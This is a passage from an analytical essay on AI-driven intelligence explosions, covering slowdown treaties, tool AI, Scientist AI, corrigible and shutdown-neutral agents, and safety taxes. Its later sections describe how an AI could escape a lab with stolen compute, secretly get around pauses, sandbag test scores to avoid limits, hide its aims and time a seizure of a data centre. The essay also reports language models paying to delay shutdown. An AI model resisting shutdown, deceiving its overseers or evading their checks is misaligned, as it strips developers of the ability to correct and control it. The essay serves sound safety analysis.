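Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states could agree to slow down together. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would also suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that satellites could easily spot a giant national AI project and that rivals could sabotage it. A treaty could still be hard to verify, because satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing. But the risk of being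 spotted and sabotaged might force a country to slow down even if it didn't want to.

Events in 2026 give the objection some support. Two months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, METR found that the company had doubled its pace. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

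The way developers measure AI's effect on their research also gives them some room to avoid slowing down. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold is a weak brake if the developer decides when it has been reached.

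OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, its safety chief Saachi Jain said, the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters described the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), and The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a product launch in a competitive market, which is evidence that companies will sometimes slow down.

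It is limited evidence about the loop, though, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, and because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Some AI leaders have also shown willingness to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the pause Anthropic has in mind as verifiable. Competitors may mean what they say and still keep going, because each would lose by stopping alone. A law that bound every developer in one country would remove much of that disadvantage, but it wouldn't bind rivals abroad.

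OpenAI's decision delayed its next Astra model by weeks. Nine three-month waits would set a developer back more than two years, which is much harder to accept without proof that its rivals are waiting too.

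## Building AI without drives and what it costs in speed

Pauses and capability limits are easier to enforce if none of the AIs involved has a reason to resist them. Developers could build AI with no goals of its own, or agents that pursue goals but don't mind being stopped. If such a design made the AI less capable, it would slow the developer who adopted it, and a less careful rival might take the lead.

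### Tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action does best on some measure. A tool then displays that action, while an agent carries it out. In tool mode, the theorem-prover would work out a better training method, print it and stop. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick its users, because neither step includes an instruction to maximise anything.

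The writer Gwern Branwen, who quotes this proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects tools to lose to agents because people are slow and can make the results worse. If a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, automating everything else can at most double the speed. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

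The other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can act can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't establish how big the advantage is, which may be modest for some abilities. Language models, for example, learn a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing what to read.

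By 2026, the market had moved the way Branwen expected, with companies such as Anthropic using agents on a large scale, including for research. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a project from idea to finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop. Hemmadi (2026) reports that Transformer Lab, a Toronto start-up, is applying its research agent, Primus, to machine learning first so that the results can improve Primus.

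*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that customers want agents. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, whether or not its developers want that. These points don't rule out using tools for AI research, but they do mean that a developer who sold only tools would give up business.

### A predictor with no goals

The most developed design for a goal-free system is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes as an alternative to agents. Its world model produces theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

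Suppose someone asks the system whether a change to the theorem-prover will raise its score. Under one theory, which has a probability of 80%, the change has a 90% chance of working. Under the only other theory, which has a probability of 20%, it has a 10% chance. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The system reports that number and has no preference about whether anyone makes the change.

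Two features should keep it that way:

- The training objective has a single best solution, the probabilities that the data support, and it doesn't depend on what happens in the world after an answer. Training therefore gives no reward for answers that steer events. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, whereas they cite evidence that current models become more prone to deception as training grows.
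- Users can ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or can't affect anything. This avoids self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote.

A team led by Bengio formalized the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). To cause serious harm despite safeguards that check its predictions, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The team argues that such patterns are rare among the predictors training could start from and that training doesn't directly reward them. It proves that if both assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The first assumption most needs evidence.

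Little evidence exists yet about a full Scientist AI system, so the loss in speed is unknown. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit developing it, announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale. If Branwen is right, a system that can't choose its own data would learn more slowly. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system's predictions can be used to design experiments, so it could identify the most informative test without running it.

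### Agents that accept correction

Another approach keeps the agent but changes how it responds to people. Nate Soares and colleagues called such an agent "corrigible" in 2015. As Thorstad lists their criteria, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
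- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

The last criterion matters most in an intelligence explosion, because an AI could accept its own shutdown and still build a successor that resists.

One early method adds a correction to the agent's values so that being off is always worth as much as staying on. If the prover values staying on at 10 and being off at 2, the correction adds 8 to being off. The prover then gains nothing by blocking the button or pressing it. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so the method fails the third criterion. The prover might leave the button out of the next version if that saved a little effort.

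*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes other proposals, including an agent that does useful work to achieve its goal of being shut down. The paper notes that many of these designs are hard to build with machine learning or to test on current systems.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's theorem does not rule out an agent that doesn't mind whether it stays on, but ordinary indifference is too fragile to keep an agent that way. If a theorem-proving agent were exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, the chance of one extra proof in the long run would make it prefer the long run.

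Thornley's design makes the lack of preference permanent. The agent prefers better results to worse ones when it compares two runs of the same length, but it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one, however much more it would achieve in the longer one. Here, an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference between two options if it picks between them at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward that trains this behaviour in simple agents. The agent faces the same situation many times without remembering what it chose before. Its reward each time is

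reward = d^(a − (i−1)/n) × c/m

Here c is the agent's score and m is the best possible score for the run length it chose, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out equal. The other part discourages the agent from repeating the same run length. In that part, i is the number of the current round, a is how many earlier rounds had the same run length as the current one, n is the number of lengths available, and d is a fixed number below 1.

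Suppose d is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in each of the first four rounds. In round five, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. Because the agent can't remember its choices, it can't alternate on purpose. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible in a run of that length.

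The next question is whether this training also stops an agent from paying to avoid shutdown. The October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests on four language models. In one example, a model is writing a summary of a legal case:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
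| Spend time on delaying it | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score delays shutdown. Thornley's agent should refuse, because delaying lowers the score whenever shutdown comes. After training, the models did refuse more often:

| Model | Paid to delay shutdown, ordinary training | Paid to delay shutdown, Thornley's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
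| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

The method made all four models less likely to give something up to delay shutdown, but each still did so in most of its answers. When the gain from delaying was small, the rates fell further, to between 45% and 73%. Two models dropped below 50%, which more random answering alone wouldn't explain. The researchers reran these tests because the order of the options had partly driven their earlier results with language models.

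The design gives less assurance about the agent's successors. In discussing the work, one of the designers conceded that the agent would create other agents if doing so looked good enough for every possible run length. The designer argued that exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and that making a capable agent without it would probably require a training process that people could notice. In a self-improvement loop, however, training new systems is the agent's job, so developers would have to train or test each successor for neutrality separately.

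### Rules in writing

Developers can also write down that a model should not have these drives. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has a section called "No other objectives" that rules out self-preservation and accumulating resources as the model's own goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the section as a public commitment about what the company intends in training.

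A rule like this slows progress almost not at all, but models have to learn it in training. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports early results showing that models have become better at following the document but still have room to improve. Palisade's shutdown tests suggest that written instructions can have a large effect, but the models in those tests read the instructions in the prompt, just before acting. A general rule also may not cover a prover that deletes a shutdown script just to finish its assigned proof, because the prover may have no aim of its own for the rule to forbid.

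### The dispute over performance

Thorstad argues that agents like Thornley's carry a high "safety tax", meaning they give up too much performance for safety. In his example, an agent collects coins on a small grid that holds two of them. It shuts down after two moves, or after five if it first steps on a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. Thornley's agent presses it only about half the time, even if the longer run would offer far more coins.

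Suppose the short run yields 1 coin and the long run yields 100. The ordinary agent collects 100, and Thornley's agent averages 50.5. Both get the top score for usefulness, because the researchers' measure compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who decides that he would be richer if he didn't pay, whether or not he went to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

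Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because scoring high on everyday usefulness would require the agent to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. Their main reply is that the agent tosses coins only in simple settings where it picks an exact run length. In the real world, any action leaves some chance of an early or a late shutdown. There the agent should behave like a person who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any moment, but who could still save for retirement.

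They also found that the training itself has little downside. In the grid tests, the new agents overtook ordinary ones on the researchers' measure within 10 million steps and finished 11% to 17% ahead, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids. The language models kept near-perfect scores on the same measure. But neither result answers Thorstad's objection to the measure itself. *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves a test of everyday usefulness to future work.

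Thorstad is right about the grid, but an AI laboratory could avoid much of the loss. The agent performs worse when staying on would take effort, and its operators can extend its run themselves if the project deserves more time. Part of the burden then shifts to the people who decide on extensions.

Operators would also have to watch for recklessness. An agent that ignores how its actions affect its chance of being shut down won't be deterred by the threat of shutdown. It might skip a safety check to improve its results, even if this made its operators almost certain to shut it down. They could then retrain it, but that would also take time.

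### What a safety tax does to a takeoff

Nobody has measured this tax on a leading model doing AI research. The effect of a given tax is easier to work out. In the baseline example, ten generations take 28.5 months. Suppose a safer design makes every generation longer by a fixed percentage:

| Extra time per generation | Months for ten generations | Capability at month 28.5, compared with the start |
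|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 1,024× |
| 10% | 31.4 | 128× |
| 25% | 35.6 | 16× |
| 100% | 57 | 2× |

A 25% tax delays the tenth generation by only about seven months. But when the untaxed developer finishes that generation, its AI is 64 times as capable as its careful rival's. Much of the delay comes from the first generation, which takes 15 months instead of 12.

A developer could reduce the loss by adopting the safer design later. If the 25% tax applied only from the fifth generation, it would add a month and a half in total, and the developer would be behind by a factor of 4 instead of 64. The safer design would still cover the later, more capable systems, in which drives are more dangerous. Waiting is risky, however, because the fourth generation may already have a drive to survive when it helps design the fifth.

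A safer design could put a developer ahead if the law rewarded it. Three-month waits between generations lengthen the baseline to 55.5 months. If regulators waived the waits for a design they trusted, a developer whose design added 25% to the baseline time without waits would finish 20 months before a rival who had to wait. Without such a law, competition favours the fastest design.

### An explosion that runs on answers

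A system with no goals could still power an intelligence explosion. Suppose a developer has a very good predictor and writes a short program around it:

1. The program asks the predictor which of a thousand changes would most improve the next predictor.
2. It makes the change with the best odds and trains the new predictor.
3. It replaces the old predictor with the new one and returns to step 1.

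Together, the predictor that only answers questions and the program that only follows a list do what a self-improving agent would do. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar loop, but a supervised one. One of their three suggested uses for Scientist AI is helping people build superintelligent AI more safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

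People could do the program's job instead, but they would slow the loop down. Using the predictor as a guardrail, another of its proposed uses, might allow a faster loop with some protection. The predictor would estimate the chance that each change leads to serious harm. The program would reject any change above a set limit, though a developer in a hurry could raise that limit.

Keeping predictors and agents apart for a long time could also make a later takeoff more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that planning tools without goals are an "accelerant" for agents, which would start with all the planning ability that had built up by the time they used the tools. It mentions developing agents sooner, while the tools are still weak, as a possible response. Agents have since spread, which has probably reduced this overhang for language models, but a very capable Scientist AI that people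 kept away from agents could create a new one.

Drives can also return through the questions people ask. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider every resource its user controls, and one of the most powerful is the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to run it as an agent. Similarly, if the program asked which plan would produce the best predictor by December, an accurate answer might include renting more computers and preventing interruptions. The predictor would have no goal that depended on anyone following this advice, but the program would follow it automatically.

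## How drives could speed up a takeoff

A drive changes the pace of a takeoff only if it leads the AI to do something its developers would not have ordered, or to do something sooner than they would have ordered it. Renting computers, for example, speeds up research just as much when a program does it on a predictor's recommendation as when an AI does it on its own initiative. In the growth model, a drive for self-improvement could change the effort, a drive for resources the compute, and a drive for self-preservation the generation time.

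### Self-improvement without an order

Omohundro's chess robot would want better algorithms because it pays for each improvement once and benefits in every later game. The price can still be too high. Bostrom pointed out that gaining intelligence costs time and effort, so an agent may sometimes prefer to have less of it. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. (He added that academics can sometimes observe something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

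Suppose the theorem-prover can double its speed by stopping work for u months. A proof that would have taken T months then takes u + T/2, including the upgrade, so upgrading saves time only if T is more than 2u. In the baseline example, where generation time falls from 12 months to 1, the first doubling is worthwhile only for a proof that would take more than two years. By the fifth generation, a doubling is worthwhile for any proof that would take more than two months. A prover might therefore make no attempt to upgrade itself early in a takeoff but try hard to do so later, even though its goal hasn't changed.

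If the prover works inside an AI company, it could act on this interest by moving compute from other work to AI research. Raising research's share of compute from 30% to 60% would double research labour, making progress 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and twice as fast if λ is 1.

The economist Robin Hanson discusses this kind of self-dealing in the Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). When owners can't see exactly what their managers are doing, the managers can serve themselves, and economists call their gains "agency rents". Hanson expects AI owners to limit these rents with incentives, as owners do with human managers. He also finds no support in the economics literature for the fear that the rents grow with the intelligence gap between an AI and its owner.

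An AI that runs thousands of experiments could probably hide a few of its own. But to double research's share of the company's compute from 30% to 60%, it would have to take more than two-fifths of the compute used for everything else. If most of that compute served customers, the company would soon get complaints.

The prover could also save time by starting the next round before anyone tells it to. If people spent two weeks reviewing each of the first nine generations in the baseline, an AI that didn't wait for the reviews could save up to 4.5 months in total.

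### Compute and money for an escaped AI

Compute enters the growth equation as C^λ, so with ten times the compute, research goes 3.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and 10 times as fast if λ is 1. An AI that escapes from a laboratory will probably have less compute than it had inside, which would slow its research.

Suppose the prover copies itself out of the laboratory when each doubling of capability takes a month there, and finds one-tenth as much compute elsewhere:

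| Where the research happens | Months per doubling | Growth in capability over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no waits | 1 | 4,096× |
| Laboratory, 3-month waits | 4 | 8× |
| Escaped AI, λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | About 14× |
| Escaped AI, λ = 1 | 10 | About 2.3× |

The escaped prover improves 3.2 or 10 times more slowly than a laboratory that never waits between generations. But if the laboratory has to wait three months between generations, the escaped prover improves faster whenever λ is below about 0.6. Pauses could therefore give an AI a new reason to escape.

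The table overestimates what the escaped AI could do. It assumes that a tenth of the compute does a tenth of the work, but training a large model requires chips that exchange data quickly, and stolen computers scattered across the internet would exchange it slowly. The AI would also lose the laboratory's staff and any data it couldn't copy.

The prover could try to earn money and rent better machines, but this may not help much. Hanson argues in Quillette that because AIs are easy to copy, competition would keep their market wages near subsistence, which for an AI is roughly the cost of running it. A prover that sold proofs at that price would have almost nothing left for research. It could earn more while no other AI could do the same work, or it could steal.

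Bostrom expected a superintelligence without rivals to seek almost unlimited resources. But he also thought that agents may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if they have no easy way to get them, or if they compete with others of similar power.

The effect could be larger if the AI's compute keeps growing with its capability. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.6. With fixed compute, r is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. Now suppose the drive leads the AI to double its compute every time its capability quadruples. This raises r by 0.25 to 1.15, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

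But by the time its capability had risen 1,024-fold, this AI would need 32 times its original compute, which it could hardly steal in secret. An AI that stayed inside a company and made the company rich might get that much compute through the ordinary budget.

### Getting around pauses

An AI that got around every three-month wait would cut the time for the baseline's ten generations from 55.5 months back to 28.5, almost doubling the average pace. It might persuade managers to waive the waits, or secretly continue the research while they thought the work had stopped.

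Early systems may not be able to do either. If only the fifth and later generations could, they would remove five of the nine waits, and the total would be 40.5 months. Each generation might not have to succeed separately. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all its successors. For example, the fifth prover could build a sixth that also ignored pauses.

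A drive for self-preservation doesn't always give an AI a reason to resist a pause. A prover that wants to survive in order to finish a proof has a reason to resist, because it would lose three months of working time and the tests people run during the pause might lead them to retrain or delete it. A prover that values running for its own sake might welcome the pause, because the pause would delay its replacement.

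### Real speed and observed speed

A takeoff can also look faster than it is. Bostrom's best-known example is the "treacherous turn", from an excerpt of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his story, driverless vehicles have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a general AI in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and starts reshaping the world to fit its own values.

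The AI in this story may hide only its aims, in which case the researchers can watch its intelligence rise gradually and still be surprised by what it does.

A second kind of concealment is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Suppose that in the baseline the AI reaches 8 times its starting capability at month 21, then hides all further gains until month 28.5. People watching the test scores would see no progress for seven and a half months and then a 128-fold jump, even though the AI's real capability had grown as gradually as before.

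It would be hard for the prover to hide its ability while improving at full speed. The developers judge it partly by its research, so it would have to produce better successors without seeming any better at producing them. If it hid its ability by doing less research, the takeoff would actually slow down.

Sandbagging can raise the actual speed of a takeoff when people use test scores to decide when to stop. An AI that kept its scores at or below 8 times the starting capability would not trigger a limit set at 16 times, so the research could continue.

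### Haste before replacement

Waiting to grow stronger makes sense for an AI only if it is likely enough to still be operating later. Suppose an AI wants to seize a data centre, and its chance of success is 20% now but would be 60% in six months. If it has a 50% chance of still operating by then, waiting gives it a 30% chance overall, so it does better to wait. If it has only a 25% chance of still operating, waiting gives it a 15% chance, so it does better to act now.

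A fast takeoff makes AI systems more likely to act in haste, since each is the newest for only a short time. In the later part of the baseline, developers get a better prover every month, and few provers would be likely to last another six months.

Haste might not speed up the takeoff. In the example, four out of five early attempts fail, and a failed attempt would alert people while the AI was still fairly weak. Ord fears that large jumps between models would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Failed early attempts would restore some of that chance and might lead to a pause.

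A prover that expects to be replaced also has less reason to improve itself. If it spends a month on an upgrade that doubles its speed, it needs another month to make up the lost work, so it has no reason to start if it expects to be gone in six weeks.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, however, describes an AI that doesn't mind being terminated because it expects its programmers to give the next system similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that makes the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something important and trust the next system more.

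### Would the owner notice?

Hanson has long doubted that one AI could get far before its owner or its rivals caught up. In 2008, he debated the question online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced the idea of a seed AI. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

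The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to build them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community. He added that information leaks help competitors copy the leader.

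Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the most important factors were "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort, and how much early wins make later ones easier. A better mouse helps an engineer slightly but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that is better at research can do the next round of research itself. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

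METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, which is evidence for Yudkowsky's view on this point. But a twofold acceleration is far from one system overtaking the world, and Hanson's point about leaks and copying still applies.

Yudkowsky brought drives into the debate through a factor he called ambition. He wrote that competitors that don't want a superior position will probably not achieve one. He also suggested that one AI might take over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs. That would speed up the AI's research only if the captured computing power were large compared with what a leading laboratory already has.

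Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, restated his case after the release of ChatGPT. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his list of what a sudden takeover would require:

- One project finds an extremely powerful innovation and keeps rivals from using it during the explosion.
- The resulting system manages enormous problems of internal coordination.
- The system is an agent with its own plans, and not merely a tool.
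- The owners' tests fail, because the explosion is too fast or because the system hid its intentions beforehand.

Hanson considers each of these unlikely. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that the writer Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he compares the scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain and says that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance. He put the overall probability at much less than 1%, according to *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson, 2023*.

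Multiplying the separate probabilities of several conditions gives the correct joint probability only if the conditions are independent. Three independent conditions with a 20% chance each have a joint probability of 0.8%. But a system capable enough to make the first condition true might also be good at planning and hiding. If that raised the chances of the second and third conditions to 60% each, the joint probability would be 7.2%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on whether the conditions are independent, which Hanson's list leaves open.

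Hanson also expects enough time for testing. He predicts that the transition to an AI-dominated economy will last roughly a decade, based on the pace of earlier economic revolutions, and he points out that large parts of the world grew together in those revolutions. In *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, one commenter objected that three past transitions are far too few to predict the length of a fourth. Another disputed the claim about shared growth, replying that humanity began with perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa and that the other hominids are gone.

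A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* who sided with Hanson argued that an AI becomes superintelligent only after its explosive growth, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. A critic replied that ordinary failings could explain it, since developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic switch to stop a training run that crossed a threshold. The critic added that even if such a switch did stop a run, managers could look at the model, find nothing wrong and decide to continue.

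Developers now watch their systems more closely than they did in 2023. Anthropic's large-scale monitoring of its AI agents supports Hanson's view that companies have good reasons to do so. Monitors can still miss things, and an owner who notices rapid growth may be pleased by it. Hanson's argument is stronger against scenarios in which an AI must steal large amounts of compute or go visibly silent for months than against those in which it improves in ways the company wants.

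A system with close rivals can still get far ahead of them. Late in a fast takeoff, a competitor three months behind can have only a small fraction of the leader's capability, even if it copies everything the leader does.

### What drives add to a race

In a race, developers already do many of the things an AI with drives would do. Its drives can speed up a takeoff only by leading it to use whatever the developers have held back.

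If a company already spends 90% of its compute on AI research, an AI that secretly took the other 10% would speed up progress by 5% with λ = 0.5 and 11% with λ = 1. If the company spent only half its compute on research, taking the rest would speed up progress by at most 41% or 100% for the same values of λ. Similarly, an AI would save no time by getting around pauses if developers never paused.

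An AI with drives might also notice opportunities that its developers had missed. But a system without drives could find the same opportunities if someone asked it to look, and developers in a race have a strong reason to ask. The AI's own initiative would matter more if the developers were too busy or too slow to ask, or if they already knew about an opportunity and had decided it was too dangerous.

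Drives would therefore add little speed to an all-out race. They could add much more after a law or an agreement had slowed every developer, because an AI that evaded the rules could use time and compute that people had left unused.

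## Why an AI that protects its goals might refuse to improve itself

An AI that evades a pause gains time for research, but it may have a reason not to use that time to build a better AI. Chalmers thought an AI's designers could make it reluctant to do so, or it could see doing so as against its own interests. An AI might also be persuaded to stop. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim addresses the argument for stopping to AI systems, in case they are more willing than humans to listen to reason.

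An AI that protects its goals has a reason to hesitate before improving itself. More capability would help with almost any goal, but a more capable successor would help only if the successor pursued the same goal.

Suppose the theorem-prover wants as many proofs as possible and expects to write 100 this year. It could build a successor able to write 200. If the successor turned out not to care about proofs, it would take over the prover's computers and write none. If the prover puts the chance of a shared goal at 40%, it expects 80 proofs from the successor and does better to carry on alone. At 60% it expects 120, so it should build the successor. More generally, building pays if

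p × g > 1

where p is the probability that the successor shares the goal and g is how many times more it would then achieve. A twofold gain requires p to be above 50%, but a tenfold gain requires only 10%. An AI with an open-ended goal might therefore refuse a small upgrade and gamble on a large one.

An AI with a limited goal should be more cautious about building a successor. If a theorem-proving AI wants to prove one particular theorem and has a 90% chance of doing so alone, it should build a successor only if the chance that the successor keeps this goal is above 90%. This holds even if a successor that kept the goal would be certain to find the proof.

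### Gans's paperclip AI

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans asked whether an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would choose to become powerful enough to take over the world. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026.

In a "jungle economy", a model from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, agents differ in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. The stronger agent loses nothing by taking it, and agents cannot form alliances. If an AI in this economy is stronger than every person and can always turn more resources into more paperclips, it ends up with everything.

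A new AI, however, starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. It robs people in order from weakest to strongest, as long as the next person owns more than the AI must spend to become strong enough to rob them. Suppose everyone owns an equal share of the world's resources, and becoming strong enough to rob the weakest fraction y of people takes y² of the total. The AI stops after robbing half the population, having seized 50% of all resources and spent 25%. If it takes only y²/4, the AI robs everyone and is left with 75%. The AI can spend only what it has already seized, so this works only if the first step requires no resources.

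Gans then made two assumptions about how an AI gains strength:

- A1: an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
- A2: becoming more powerful requires abilities specific to gaining power.

Together they mean that the paperclip AI needs a specialist "offspring" whose goal is power. Gans defended A1 by arguing that specialists learn faster and reach a higher level than generalists, a point Charles Babbage made about mental work in 1832.

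Under Gans's definition, switching on another AI creates a control problem if three conditions hold. The AI that made it then loses all its resources to the new one.

| Condition | A person switches on a powerful paperclip AI | A paperclip AI switches on a power-seeking AI | A paperclip AI switches on a research AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new AI has different interests from its maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
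| It wants more than its maker and everyone no stronger than its maker own together | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| It is stronger than its maker | Yes | Yes | No |

The power-seeking offspring would use everything it seized to become stronger. The paperclip AI would be too weak to protect its own resources, so it would lose them and make no paperclips. If it does not turn the offspring on, it makes at least some. Requiring the offspring to hand over whatever it didn't need would not help, because the offspring would have a use for everything.

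The paperclip AI can safely switch on a research specialist, because the specialist has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. Neither AI will switch on a power-seeker, because they couldn't control it this way. Gans concluded that the paperclip AI would have to get its resources by trade, which would leave people no worse off.

This result limits the seizure of power much more than it limits research. A theorem-prover in Gans's model could switch on one research specialist after another, so an intelligence explosion might continue. The model also depends on a clear line between research and power, which may not exist, because discovering how to build much better AI could make an AI very powerful.

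Gans considered whether the paperclip AI could avoid the conflict by giving its offspring the goal of fetching resources for paperclips. The offspring would have no further purpose once it had fetched enough. But it could never be certain that it would not be needed again, so it might keep running and gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This shows only that a conflict is possible. An offspring that simply wanted paperclips to exist would share its maker's interests, and the first condition would not hold.

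Without A1, the result fails. An AI that can learn to gain power by itself does not need to create another AI that could threaten it, and if building strength requires few enough resources, it takes everything. Gans acknowledged this, and left it to AI researchers to find out whether a single system could keep its original goals through such a large change. Today's general-purpose models make A1 doubtful, since one model can solve maths problems, write software and break into a company's network.

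### Salib's case that AIs face the same problem as people

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib reached a broader conclusion without assuming A1. The usual argument for fearing advanced AI is that a capable system could have almost any goal, would probably seek survival and resources to pursue it, and would be hard to align. These claims apply whether a person or an AI builds the system, so an AI that understood them would have much the same reason as people to avoid making something smarter than itself.

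An AI seems to have one advantage over humans in passing its goals to a successor. Human values are vague and hard to write down, but an AI's objective function, the formula that scored it in training, is code that it could copy.

An AI can't preserve its goal by copying it into a successor if the goal refers to the AI itself. For example, an AI might earn reward only for the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with the same code would earn reward only for its own paperclips, so the two would compete for steel, and the successor would be better at getting it. Salib expects such goals to be common because developers have to reward a system for what it does. A system that earned reward whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little.

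That inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI that trains alone could learn to value either making paperclips itself or there being more paperclips. The two always happen together in its training. A theorem-prover, for example, might come to care whether a theorem has a proof without caring who wrote it.

The AI could also keep its objective function in one place and share it with its successor, so that both gained or lost reward together. Or it could retrain itself, leaving only one AI. Salib argues that neither method would protect what the AI cares about, because the AI may not care about its objective function at all.

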